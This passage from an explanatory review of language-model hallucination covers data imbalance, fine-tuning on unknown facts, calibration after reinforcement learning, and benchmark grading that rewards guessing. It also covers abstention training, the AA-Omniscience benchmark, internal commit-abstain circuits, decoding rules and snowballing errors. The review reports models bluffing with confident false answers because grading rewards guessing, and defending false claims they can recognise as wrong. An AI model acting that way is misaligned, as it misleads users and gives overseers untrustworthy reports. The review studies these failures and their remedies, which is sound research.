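where P is the ratio of common to rare statements, and α and P₀ are constants fitted to the data. Doubling the imbalance from 2:1 to 4:1 therefore raises R as much as doubling it from 50:1 to 100:1. Zhang and colleagues found the same kind of relationship for model size and for the length of the prompt relative to the part that distinguishes it.

They then used the fitted formulas to predict errors in models with up to 13 billion parameters, fine-tuned on artificial facts in ordinary language. The predictions were off by 8.0% on average, so a true rate of 50% would typically come out as 46% or 54%. The fit is good, but the formula can hold only over a limited range because R can't keep rising forever. For the larger commercial models, Zhang and colleagues give individual examples but no measured rates.

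Larger models make more of these errors, even though they did better in the studies of rare facts. The two findings are compatible because a larger model can store more rare facts and still confuse two prompts that differ by one word. Such confusion can also occur with popular subjects. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) identified a class of false answers in LLaMA-3-8B that had internal signals resembling those of correct answers and occurred mainly for popular subjects.

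According to the formula, adding text in the same proportions leaves R unchanged, because P is a ratio. Developers would have to add examples of the rarer association or remove some of the more common one.

### False and outdated text

A model also learns the falsehoods in its training text. Suppose 80 of 100 passages on a subject repeat a myth and the other 20 correct it. A calibrated base model gives the myth a probability of 80%, and with greedy decoding it always repeats the myth. Adding a thousand more passages in the same proportions would not change either result.

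*Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025), a survey, uses the term "imitative falsehoods" for errors that models copy from their training data. It also lists contradictory sources and outdated facts as causes of hallucination.

Better training data can correct a myth, but it can't include the outcome of an event that hasn't happened yet. Developers can train new facts into an existing model, though this can damage related knowledge. *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating* (2026) updated individual facts in four models and then tested connected facts. Some answers changed from right to wrong, more often when the correct answer was an entity that many other facts refer to.

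### Adding facts through fine-tuning

Fine-tuning, in which developers train a base model further on a smaller dataset, can also make the model wrong about facts it previously got right. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues studied this in PaLM 2-S, a Google model, in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024). They asked the model each question with ten different sets of examples in the prompt, and for each set they took its most probable answer and 16 random samples. They classed a fact as highly known if the most probable answer was right every time, maybe known if it was right only some of the time, weakly known if only random samples were ever right, and unknown if none of the 170 answers was right.

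Gekhman and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on different mixtures, each with the same number of examples. The test questions were about other facts, so the model had to rely on what it already knew. The table compares stopping training at the best point, usually after 5 to 10 passes through the data, with training for 50 passes.

| Fine-tuning data | All test questions, best point | All test questions, 50 passes | Highly known facts, best point | Highly known facts, 50 passes |
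|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known facts only | 40.5% | 40.0% | 98.7% | 98.4% |
| "Maybe known" facts only | 43.6% | 43.2% | 98.4% | 97.5% |
| Unknown facts only | 37.5% | 25.8% | 95.6% | 55.8% |

Accuracy fell roughly in proportion to the number of unknown examples the model had learned, even on kinds of questions absent from the fine-tuning data. The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones, so stopping early avoided most of the drop. Removing the unknown examples also prevented it.

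A third remedy was to replace the answers to the unknown examples with "I don't know". When half the training examples were unknown and training stopped at the best point, the model answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right. Without the replacement, it answered every question and got 43.0% right. As a share of all questions, wrong answers fell from 57% to about 22%, and correct answers fell from 43% to about 36%.

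Later work reproduced the damage in other models. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 models on equal numbers of known and unknown facts. The smallest model's accuracy on other facts it had known fell from a peak of 93% to 78%. Fine-tuning on known facts alone did not cause this decline. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) reproduced the effect with more varied instruction data.

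Kaplan and colleagues compared three explanations: fine-tuning might teach the model to answer whether or not it knows, the model might run out of storage, or new facts might interfere with old ones that have similar internal representations. They taught the model which countries fictional places belonged to. Some had realistic names, such as "Bergadena" (from Bergamo and Pasadena), and others had random codes for names. The first two explanations predict similar damage from both kinds of name.

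With a million new facts, the realistic names lowered accuracy on existing facts by 39 points, while the codes lowered it by no more than 4. With 10,000 new facts, making the names less realistic in steps reduced the drop from 10.3 points to 7.2, 3.8 and 2.1. This is strong evidence for interference. But the experiment covered only one kind of question, so it doesn't explain why Gekhman and colleagues saw damage spread to other kinds.

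Zucchet and colleagues had found a similar collapse in their small models within the first few hundred steps of fine-tuning on new people. Mixing in biographies from the original training data reduced the final loss but didn't prevent the initial drop. Kaplan and colleagues had more success with self-distillation, which penalizes changes in the model's output probabilities relative to an earlier copy. It reduced the loss on known facts from about 15 points to 2, and the model still learned almost as many new facts. On 15,000 ordinary instruction examples, it reduced the loss from 7.4 points to 1.7.

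### Wrong beliefs and short lists

In the experiment with fictional places, every answer was a country name. After the model learned that Bergadena is in Greece, it could also place Milan in Greece. A mask that limited the output to real countries would not have prevented that error. Overshadowing errors can also occur when the model is limited to a short list of answers, because the wrong answer is often the right answer to a similar question.

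A short list of possible answers makes a lucky guess more likely. On PopQA, models tended to score higher on questions with few possible answers, such as those about a subject's country or sport, and the subject's popularity mattered less. The models could guess a nationality from a person's name or choose the most common answer, such as "red" for a color, so their higher scores don't show that they knew more facts.

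The reversal curse is an exception, because seeing the right answer can help a model recognize it. When Calderon and colleagues turned their questions into multiple choice, the models no longer did worse on reverse questions. Nine of the 13 did better on them than on the direct ones, and the other four did about equally well on both. However, each question had only four options, and the researchers already knew that one was correct. A list of every band in the world would help a model much less in naming the one that first played at the Boardwalk.

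## Calibration, rewards for guessing, and the decision to answer

A model that never learned a fact can still avoid saying something false by declining to answer. To decline at the right times, it needs a reasonably accurate estimate of how likely its answer is to be right, and an incentive to act on that estimate. Pretraining tends to produce good estimates, but later training can distort them, and most tests don't reward declining.

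### How training changes calibration

The pretraining penalty is lowest when a model's probabilities match the data. Suppose a phrase continues with one word 70% of the time and another 30%. A model that gives the first word a probability of 70% has an average penalty of 0.61. At 90% the average is 0.76, because the penalty is large whenever the second word comes up, and at 99% it is 1.39. Kalai and colleagues cite a proof that minimizing penalties of this kind leads to calibration.

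The best-known measurement comes from OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4, and Kalai and colleagues reproduce it in their preprint. OpenAI compared the probabilities GPT-4 gave to the options A, B, C and D with how often those options were right. The average gap was 0.7 percentage points for the base model and 7.4 points after reinforcement learning.

Rewarding only correct answers can make a model overconfident. Suppose option A has a 60% chance of being right and option B has 40%. A model that picks them in those proportions is right 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of the time, while one that always picks A is right 60% of the time. The reward therefore pushes the probability of A toward 100%, although A is still wrong 40% of the time.

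Qwen3-14B, a newer model than GPT-4, had a similar problem. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) had it judge whether its own answers were true and recorded the probability it gave to "True". They scored these probabilities by their average squared difference from the outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so lower scores are better. Qwen3-14B scored 0.314 on the trivia set TriviaQA and 0.544 on NQ-Open, another set of factual questions. Both scores are worse than the 0.25 it would have got by always giving 50%.

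The model's probabilities were on the wrong scale, but they still partly separated right answers from wrong ones. In a random pair of one right and one wrong answer, the right one had the higher probability about 78% of the time on TriviaQA and 65% on NQ-Open. A simple correction fitted on 500 other trivia questions improved the scores to 0.189 and 0.237 without changing the order of the answers.

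The confidence that models report has also been inaccurate. In June 2025, most models tested on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, had calibration errors above 70%, and no reported accuracy reached 30%. Kalai and colleagues caution against using calibration error to measure hallucination, because a model that is always wrong has an error of zero if it always reports 0% confidence, and a model that is always right has an error of 100% if it does the same.

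### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". An answer with probability p of being right earns p points on average, while abstaining earns zero. Some answer always has a chance of being right, so abstaining is never the best choice. A random guess at someone's birthday earns 1/365 of a point on average. Shortening the list of possible answers increases the expected score from guessing, since a blind guess earns an average of a quarter of a point with four options and half a point with two.

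Kalai and colleagues prove this for any grader that gives abstentions no credit. A few tests do give credit for abstaining. BBQ, a test of social bias, includes questions such as which of two people seen running from an explosion planted the bomb. The correct option is that nobody can know.

An experiment with two of OpenAI's models illustrates the incentive. Kalai and colleagues ran both on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, first without mentioning the scoring and then telling them to always make a best guess.

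| Model and instruction | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini, scoring not mentioned | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini, scoring not mentioned | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5 mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

Without the instruction to guess, o4-mini has higher accuracy than GPT-5 mini, although it gives more than three times as many wrong answers. Deducting a tenth of a point per error would put GPT-5 mini ahead. When told to guess, GPT-5 mini answered many more questions, but fewer than one in ten of the extra answers were right. Most of its earlier abstentions were therefore good decisions, but an abstention lowers accuracy as much as a wrong answer does.

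Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks in June 2025 to find out how common such grading is. Eight came from two popular leaderboards, and the other two were Humanity's Last Exam and SWE-bench, a test of fixing software. Nine of the ten grade answers as right or wrong and give no credit for abstaining. SWE-bench, for example, gives a faulty patch and an admission of uncertainty the same score.

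WildBench is the exception. In it, a language model grades replies to real users from 1 to 10. Even there, "I don't know" might get a 3 or 4 for not helping the user, while a fair reply with factual errors can get a 5 or 6. Several of the other benchmarks also use language models as graders, and these sometimes accept long wrong answers, which also rewards bluffing.

### Stating the cost of an error

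The proposed remedy is to deduct points for errors and tell the model how many. If an error costs L points, an answer with probability p of being right earns p − L(1 − p) on average. This is above zero only if p is greater than L/(1 + L). To make answering worthwhile only above a chosen confidence t, the penalty must be

L = t/(1 − t).

The last column of the table gives the average score for an answer that has an 80% chance of being right.

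| Confidence target t | Penalty for an error | Average score at 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.6 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −1.0 |

The 2025 preprint mistakenly gives a penalty of 2 for t = 0.75. A penalty of 2 corresponds to t = 2/3, and the 2026 article uses 3 for t = 0.75.

With N equally likely answers, a blind guess stops being worthwhile once the penalty for a wrong answer exceeds 1/(N − 1) of a point. That is 1/364 of a point for a birthday, 1/3 for a question with four options and a full point for a question with two. A test with few possible answers therefore needs a much larger penalty to discourage blind guessing than one with many.

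School exams have long used such penalties, and Kalai and colleagues give India's JEE and NEET entrance exams and earlier versions of the American SAT as examples. They propose stating the penalty in each question, and doing this in the main benchmarks instead of in separate hallucination tests. One model can then do best under every penalty by adjusting when it answers, whereas with a hidden penalty, a model that abstains more often does best under some penalties and one that answers more often does best under others.

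In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues ran four models on SimpleQA to test how scoring affects whether a simple safeguard is worth using. With the safeguard, a model answers twice and abstains if it judges the two answers inconsistent. The table covers the version of the test that did not state the scoring. The shares of wrong answers are calculated from the published scores with and without a one-point penalty, so they may be off by a point.

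| Model | Right | Wrong | Right with safeguard | Wrong with safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

The safeguard removed between a third and two thirds of the errors but lowered accuracy in every model, so a developer who cared only about accuracy would reject it. When the prompt stated the scoring rule, the safeguard improved every model's score at every penalty. When there was no penalty, Kalai and colleagues used a version that chose the better of the two answers instead of abstaining.

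Without the safeguard, the models abstained more often as the stated target rose, but not often enough. All four scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so they would have scored higher by never answering. The negative scores at a penalty of 3 mean that fewer than 75% of each model's answers were right, although answering was worthwhile only above 75% confidence.

### Objections to the incentive account

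The experiment shows that scoring models on accuracy penalizes a useful safeguard. It doesn't show that developers have rejected safeguards for this reason, or how much hallucination would disappear if the benchmarks changed. OpenAI released GPT-5 mini even though it was less accurate than o4-mini on SimpleQA, so benchmark scores evidently aren't the only factor in release decisions.

An earlier round of experiments by Terven and colleagues gives more direct evidence that the reward itself matters. They trained three small and mid-sized models with each of two rewards. One gave a point for a correct answer and nothing otherwise, while the other also penalized errors. On two sets of questions, the models trained with the penalty did better in all six comparisons when the test penalized errors. Qwen3-14B averaged 0.034 points per trivia question when trained with the penalty and −0.133 when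 trained without it. Some advantage was to be expected, because the test scored answers the same way as the second reward.

Stating a penalty is much less effective if the model can't judge its own answers. When Terven and colleagues gave the untrained Qwen3-14B a confidence target of 65% or 85%, it answered 79.4% of trivia questions and got 42.9% of those wrong. Similarly, changing the size of the penalty made almost no difference in Kim and Jung's multiple-choice tests.

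People also rarely state a confidence target when they ask a question, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge. A model could learn to be cautious when a prompt mentions penalties and still guess in ordinary conversation. The right penalty also depends on the subject. A wrong guess about an acronym does less harm than one about how many people an elevator can carry. Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that tests AI models, adds that attempts that might fail are useful in some work, such as writing new software features, but that models should never make up facts.

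Dividing responses into right, wrong and abstaining also leaves out useful replies. "Sometime in autumn" is a better answer to the birthday question than a random date or "I don't know". Other useful replies include a clarifying question or an answer labelled as a guess. Kalai and colleagues describe their three categories as a practical simplification.

Kalai and colleagues argue that web search does not solve the problem, because right-or-wrong grading still rewards guessing whenever a search finds no clear answer, and some questions have no answer. Their argument is sound, but search does leave fewer opportunities to guess because it supplies some of the missing facts.

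### Training for honest confidence

One way to change the incentive is to reward accurate statements of confidence. In *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), Damani, Puri and colleagues train a model to give an answer together with a confidence q between 0 and 1. The reward is

c − (q − c)²,

where c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If the answer has a 60% chance of being right, reporting 60% earns 0.36 on average, while reporting 100% earns only 0.20. In general, the best report is the true probability p, which earns p² on average, so the model also has a reason to choose the answer most likely to be right. Damani and colleagues found that this greatly improved calibration without reducing accuracy.

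This reward doesn't teach a model to abstain. Its expected value, p², is never negative when the model reports its confidence accurately, so even a very unlikely answer is worth giving. The user gets a false date labeled "1% confident" unless other software withholds it.

Other methods directly train a model to decide whether to answer. Terven and colleagues describe R-Tuning, which fine-tunes a model on examples that express uncertainty about questions that seem to be beyond its knowledge, and TruthRL, which gives different rewards for correct answers, abstentions and errors. In their own October 2026 study, they compared this kind of reinforcement learning with a separate program that decides which answers to release.

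For a confidence target t, their reward was 1 − t for a right answer, −t for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. These are Kalai and colleagues' scores multiplied by 1 − t. They trained four variants of Qwen3-14B on 504 trivia questions with targets of 60%, 75% and 90%, then tested them on new questions with targets of 65% and 85%.

The alternative left the model unchanged. A filter released an answer only if the model's own corrected confidence exceeded the target. A learned selector applied the same rule with a better confidence estimate, from a small set of added weights trained on 8,000 of the model's answers to tell right from wrong. The table gives averages per 100 trivia questions, calculated from the published rates.

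| Method | Right | Wrong | Not answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, told the target | 45.3 | 34.1 | 20.6 |
| Best reinforcement-learning variant | 21.5 | 6.1 | 72.4 |
| Filter with the model's own confidence | 15.6 | 4.6 | 79.8 |
| Learned selector | 26.4 | 4.5 | 69.1 |

Every method that removed most of the errors also removed many correct answers. The selector had the best balance, with about 11 more correct answers than the filter and no increase in errors. Part of this gain came from the 85% target, where the filter released only 2 of 2,000 answers. At the 65% target, both released answers to about 40% of the questions, and 16.2% of the selector's answers were wrong, compared with 23.0% of the filter's.

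Terven and colleagues found no reliable differences among the four reinforcement-learning variants, whose results varied widely between training runs. They identify one difficulty with the reward, which is that training samples several responses to each question and compares each response's reward with the average of the others. If all the responses are answers, a higher target lowers every reward by the same amount, which the comparison cancels out. The target affects the comparison only when some responses abstain and others don't. The training set was also small, at 504 questions, so the results don't show that reinforcement learning can't teach abstention.

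The selector did not work well on other questions. On NQ-Open, it released answers to 9.5% of questions and got 43.0% of those wrong, scoring slightly below never answering. Some of the answers marked wrong were correct but worded differently. Terven and colleagues reviewed 150 responses and found 40 that the automatic grader had wrongly rejected. Correcting these brought the selector's score closer to zero but still didn't establish that answering was better than not answering.

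### AA-Omniscience

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) is a widely used test that penalizes errors. The original version had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six areas, including law, health and software engineering. The main score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so it runs from −100 to 100, and abstaining counts as zero. Each wrong answer therefore carries a penalty of 1, which is equivalent to a confidence target of 50%.

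The test also reports a hallucination rate, which Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines as

wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + abstentions).

The denominator leaves out questions the model answered correctly, so the hallucination rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give the right one. If a model gets 60 of 100 questions right, gets 10 wrong and abstains on 30, its main score is 50 and its hallucination rate is 10/40, or 25%, although only 10% of its responses are false.

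Version 1.1, from October 2026, dropped questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores. Claude Fable 5.2 leads at its highest effort setting, with a score of 67 and an accuracy of 79%. These figures imply that about 12% of its answers were wrong and that its hallucination rate was somewhat above 50%. Two versions of Gemini 4, Carbon and Argon, have the lowest hallucination rates, at 4% each. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, is next at 8%. A low rate doesn't require much knowledge, and a model that never answered would have a rate of 0% and a score of 0.

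The best models have improved a great deal since Artificial Analysis launched the test in November 2025, when all but three models gave more wrong answers than right ones. But more accurate models haven't always been more cautious. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* notes that Opus 5 scored 7 points higher than its predecessor while its hallucination rate rose by 14 points to 50%, because it answered more often when uncertain.

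A comparison of two later models shows how the penalty balances these effects. On the original questions, Artificial Analysis (2026) measured an accuracy of 67.2% and a hallucination rate of 72.6% for Claude Fable 5.1, compared with 65.4% and 63.6% for Claude Fable 5. Fable 5.1's shares of right and wrong answers were both about 1.8 percentage points higher, so the two models tied at about 43. With a penalty of 3 points per wrong answer, Fable 5.1 would have scored about −4 and Fable 5 about −1. Fable 5 is therefore the better choice for users for whom errors are especially harmful.

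These results also count toward the company's overall model ranking, the Intelligence Index. Accuracy on AA-Omniscience makes up 10% of the index and avoiding hallucinations another 5%, according to Raschka's *AA Intelligence Index*. Under these weights, a model that gets half the questions right and abstains on the rest gains from another guess only if the guess is more likely to be right than wrong. At least one prominent ranking has therefore removed the incentive for blind guessing from part of its score.

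### Recognizing a name without knowing the facts

Researchers have also looked for the decision to answer inside the models. Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku by identifying features, which are patterns of internal activity that correspond to concepts. When someone asked the model a question, features for being unable to answer were active by default. A familiar name activated "known entity" features, which suppressed these default features.

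The model therefore answered basketball when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but declined to answer when asked the same about Michael Batkin, an invented name. When the researchers activated the features for known entities, the model answered that Batkin plays chess.

This mechanism can fail without any interference, because a model can recognize a name without having learned the requested fact. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous one that he hadn't written. His name was apparently familiar enough to suppress the default refusal. Such errors are likely for people who appear often in a model's training data but not in enough detail.

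### The Commit-Abstain Circuit

*The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studies ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. The models received questions that nobody can answer definitively, questions about passages that lack the requested information, and multi-step questions with a necessary document removed, along with answerable questions for comparison.

The commit-abstain margin is measured just before a model writes its first token. It is the model's highest score for a token that would not begin an abstention, minus its highest score for one that would, such as "Unsure". A positive margin favors answering. The sign of the margin matched whether the models went on to answer or abstain in 97.6% of cases.

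The margin was usually lower for unanswerable questions, so the models had some information about which questions they couldn't answer. It was still positive for 27% of the unanswerable questions, ranging from 11% for one Qwen model to 41% for one Gemma model. Nguyen and colleagues call these cases "unsupported commitment" and regard them as failures to use available information.

To find the parts responsible, they attached an adjustable gate to every attention head and every feed-forward layer, the two main types of component in a transformer. They trained the gates to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones. They then applied pressure to open all the gates and, in a separate run, to close them all. Gates on unimportant components moved with the pressure, while gates on important ones resisted it. The circuit consists of the components whose gates resisted,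 a median of 5.2% of the total.

The components that pushed the model toward answering tended to be in earlier layers, while those that pushed it toward abstaining came later and often didn't reverse the decision. Making the abstaining components up to three times as strong reduced answers to unanswerable questions from 29.6% to 19.7%, but increased refusals of answerable questions from 32.0% to 41.5%. Even making them a thousand times as strong didn't eliminate the unsupported answers.

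The components that favored answering also carried information about whether a question had an answer. When Nguyen and colleagues removed them, the models answered more often, not less, and their margins became much worse at separating answerable questions from unanswerable ones.

Nguyen and colleagues then trained a small network to decide from the circuit's activity whether the model should answer. Its decisions were right 81.4% of the time, compared with 69.2% for decisions based on the models' own margins. Refusals of answerable questions fell from 32.0% to 12.7%, so the improvement didn't come from refusing more questions of every kind. A similar network that used randomly chosen components outside the circuit did little better than the margins. The circuit-based network also improved the decisions of all ten models and two larger ones on two sets of questions it had not been trained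 on, by 6.9 points on average.

The result supports the idea that models often have usable information about when to abstain, but that information may not be confined to the circuit. HaMI, an existing detector that reads a model's internal activity more broadly, averaged about 79% in the same tests and beat the new method in 10 of 30 accuracy comparisons. Some of the gain may also come from the network's labeled examples and tuned threshold, since the margin used a fixed threshold of zero.

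In Claude 3.5 Haiku, refusal was the default and recognition suppressed it, while in the ten open models, the tendency to answer built up first and abstention came later. The two accounts could both be accurate, because the models, methods and questions all differed. Nguyen and colleagues also studied only questions that the available information didn't answer. Their network doesn't test whether a model's answer to an answerable question is right, so it could let the model answer a question about someone's birthday with the wrong date.

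## How the choice of the next token adds errors

A decoding rule chooses each token using the model's probabilities. The rule can pick a wrong token even when the right one has the highest probability. Greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token, avoids that error. Other errors remain under any rule because the probabilities themselves are wrong or carry no information.

### One question under several decoding rules

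Suppose a model has to name the season in which someone was born, and each season is a single token. It gives autumn 60%, summer 25%, spring 10% and winter 5%. At temperature T, token i has the probability

pᵢ(T) = pᵢ^(1/T) / (the sum of pⱼ^(1/T) over all tokens j).

At T = 0.5, the squared probabilities are 0.36, 0.0625, 0.01 and 0.0025. They sum to 0.435, so autumn's probability rises to 0.36/0.435, or 83%. At T = 2, it falls to 43%. As T approaches zero, sampling turns into greedy decoding.

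Nucleus sampling, also called top-p, keeps the most probable tokens until their total probability reaches p and discards the rest. With p = 0.8, only autumn and summer remain, and autumn's probability becomes 0.60/0.85, or 71%.

The table shows the chance of a wrong answer. In the last column, the model has no information and gives each season 25%.

| Decoding rule | Person born in autumn | Person born in summer | No information |
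|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 0% | 100% | 75% |
| Temperature 0.5 | 17% | 86% | 75% |
| Temperature 1 | 40% | 75% | 75% |
| Temperature 2 | 57% | 72% | 75% |
| Top-p 0.8, temperature 1 | 29% | 71% | 75% |

Only the errors in the autumn column come from decoding. In the summer column, the model gives a wrong answer the highest probability, so sampling beats greedy decoding only by chance. In the last column, every decoding rule does equally badly on average.

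On questions with these probabilities, a calibrated model's top answer would be right 60% of the time. Greedy decoding would therefore be wrong on 40% of them, and sampling at temperature 1 would be wrong on 56.5%. Sampling adds 16.5 percentage points of error, and the other 40 come from what the model has not learned. *Toward Epistemic Stability* (2026) draws the same distinction for industrial uses. It says a lower temperature makes answers more repeatable but can't prevent errors that come from missing, outdated or incorrect knowledge.

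### A bound on improbable tokens

Truncated sampling limits the output space. Top-k sampling, for example, keeps only the k most probable tokens at each step. With k = 50, there are 50^1,000 (about 10^1,699) possible responses of 1,000 tokens, compared with 10^5,000 for a full vocabulary of 100,000 tokens. Greedy decoding sets the tightest possible limit of one response per prompt, and that response is false if the person in the example was born in summer.

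Truncation prevents rare nonsensical tokens, which matter because even a small chance of one at each step adds up over a long text. But it also removes improbable tokens that are true. If the person was born in spring, top-p sampling with p = 0.8 discards the right answer and raises the chance of error from 90% to 100%.

### Early attempts to make decoding more factual

In *Factuality Enhanced Language Models for Open-Ended Text Generation*, Lee, Ping and colleagues (2022) compared greedy decoding with nucleus sampling in base models of up to 530 billion parameters. The models continued sentences on topics covered by Wikipedia, and the researchers measured the share of names, dates and similar items in the continuations that did not appear in the relevant article. For the largest model, the share was 33.3% with nucleus sampling at p = 0.9 and 20.9% with greedy decoding. However, greedy decoding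 often got stuck repeating the same sentence, which is a serious drawback.

Their compromise, factual-nucleus sampling, rests on the idea that random choices do more harm late in a sentence. Many continuations of "Samuel Witwer's father" can be true, but few can after "Samuel Witwer's father is a". The method therefore shrinks the nucleus as the sentence goes on:

p_t = max(ω, p × λ^(t−1)),

where t is the token's position in the sentence, λ sets how fast the nucleus shrinks, and ω is a minimum. With p = 0.9, λ = 0.9 and ω = 0.3, the nucleus falls to 0.59 by the fifth token and reaches the minimum at the twelfth. It returns to 0.9 at the next sentence. In a model with 1.3 billion parameters, this lowered the share of unsupported items from 52.4% to 42.1%, close to the 39.9% of greedy decoding, with much less repetition.

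Even with greedy decoding, the largest model named Gayle Forman instead of Nicholas Sparks as the author of the novel behind the film *The Best of Me*. Greedy decoding involves no random draw, so less randomness could not have prevented the error.

In *DoLa*, Chuang, Xie and colleagues (2023) tried to correct the probabilities instead. A transformer processes text in layers and normally computes token probabilities from the last one, but researchers can compute them from earlier layers too. In the paper's example, where the correct answer is Olympia, the capital of Washington State, "Seattle" is probable in every layer, while the probability of "Olympia" rises only in the later ones. At each step, DoLa picks the earlier layer whose probabilities differ most from the last layer's. It then divides each token's final probability by its probability in that earlier layer and rescales the results.

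Suppose Seattle has a probability of 50% in both layers, while Olympia rises from 10% to 40%. The ratios are 1 and 4, so after rescaling Seattle has 20% and Olympia has 80%. Using ratios could also give nonsensical tokens high scores, since a token that rose from one in a billion to one in a million would score 1,000. DoLa therefore excludes any token whose final-layer probability is less than a tenth of the top token's.

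On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, DoLa raised the share of LLaMA-7B's answers that were both true and informative from 26.9% to 40.8%. In *Steering off Course*, Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) tested DoLa on ten models using the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, but found clear improvements only in Pythia and the first generation of Llama. Llama 7B's accuracy rose from 26% to 32%, while Llama 3 8B stayed at 32% and Qwen 2 72B fell from 44% to 39%. In the models they examined, right and wrong answers gained probability at the same layer, so comparing layers did little to distinguish them.

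*A Controlled Study of Decoding-Time Truthfulness Methods on Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (Sun, 2026) compared 15 methods, mainly on the post-trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct. On TruthfulQA, DoLa scored one point below greedy decoding and a temperature of 0.3 scored one point above it. Both differences are too small to matter. Prompting the model to reason step by step added 12 points, but this gain was measured on 200 questions with a single automated judge. Scores can depend heavily on the judge, since three judges gave the same greedy answers scores between 39% and 61%.

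### Temperature in newer models

*From Confidence to Collapse in LLM Factual Robustness* (2025) isolated the effect of decoding by taking questions that each model had answered correctly and asking them ten more times at various temperatures. Every model became less accurate as the temperature rose. Small Llama models lost more than 60% of their accuracy in some cases, while GPT-4o mini lost less. The test excluded questions that the models had first answered wrong, so it could not measure whether sampling also corrects some errors.

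Tests on all questions show much smaller effects. *Blind Men and the Elephant* compared temperatures of 0 and 1 in four recent open models, using 1,094 questions about rare facts. The share of questions on which a model gave every correct answer changed by less than half a percentage point. In *Evaluation of Contextual Understanding in Large Language Models* (2026), most models also did about equally well at both temperatures on questions about a supplied text. The exception was an older model, Falcon-7B, whose answers became less similar to the reference answers, with the score falling from 0.60 to 0.47.

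A likely reason is that newer models put nearly all their probability on one answer. If the top answer has a probability of 98%, sampling at temperature 1 picks a different answer only 2% of the time. Most of the remaining errors would then also occur under greedy decoding.

*How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (Roig, 2026) tested 35 open models on questions about supplied documents at temperatures of 0, 0.4, 0.7 and 1. A temperature of 0 gave the best accuracy in 60% of 90 combinations of model, document length and hardware. With the shortest documents, the best and worst temperatures typically differed by about 2 points, while the best and worst models differed by more than 70.

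Roig also warns that a temperature of zero can increase hallucination, but the evidence for this is weak. One of the three higher settings tested produced the fewest invented answers in 53% of combinations, but this would happen about 75% of the time if temperature made no difference. There is stronger evidence that a temperature of zero increases endless repetition. With 200,000 tokens of input, 2.59% of GLM 4.7's responses ran on until they hit the length limit at temperature 0, compared with 0.05% at temperature 1.

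Developers can't always choose the temperature. *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, includes an error message stating that only the default temperature of 1 is supported. A developer's post, *Anyone else hit breaking changes migrating from Opus 4.6 to 4.7?*, reports a similar restriction for Claude.

### Snowballing

A wrong token does more damage when the rest of the response has to agree with it. *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023) showed this with three sets of 500 yes-or-no questions. One set asked whether a number was prime, another whether a US senator from a given state had attended a given college, and the third whether a list of flights connected two cities. More than 95% of the time, ChatGPT and GPT-4 started with "yes" or "no" and then explained their answer. Zhang and colleagues argue that a transformer can't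 reliably solve such problems in the single step that produces the first word.

On average, ChatGPT got 60% of the questions wrong and GPT-4 got 83% wrong. For example, GPT-4 wrongly answered that 9677 is not prime and gave 13 × 745 as its factorization. Asked in a new session whether 13 divides 9677, GPT-4 correctly answered no. In such checks, GPT-4 rejected 87% of its false justifications and ChatGPT rejected 67%. The models had produced claims that they could recognize as false, apparently because the claims fit the first word of their answers.

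The error rates should be read with some caution because every question in a set had the same correct answer. A model that tended to start with the other word would get nearly all of them wrong. That tendency doesn't explain why the models later rejected their own evidence. On the flight and senator questions, they first answered "yes", then answered "no" when asked about the claim they had used as support.

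Raising the temperature to 0.9 left GPT-4's error rate at 82%. Zhang and colleagues expect truncated sampling not to help either, because choosing from fewer tokens can only make an immediate "yes" or "no" more likely. A mask that allowed only those two words would have removed the false factorizations but not the wrong answers.

Asking the models to think step by step worked far better, cutting the error rate to 9% for ChatGPT and 4% for GPT-4, because the models no longer had to answer before reasoning through the problem. Current reasoning models do this without being prompted to, and the Qwen3 "thinking" models tested by Sinha and colleagues did not compound their own errors.

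Errors can still snowball if the reasoning contains a false step. GPT-4 still got 58 questions wrong, and 55 of those responses included a claim that it rejected when asked about it separately. *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) found that invented facts in a model's reasoning made a false final answer more likely.

### Longer answers

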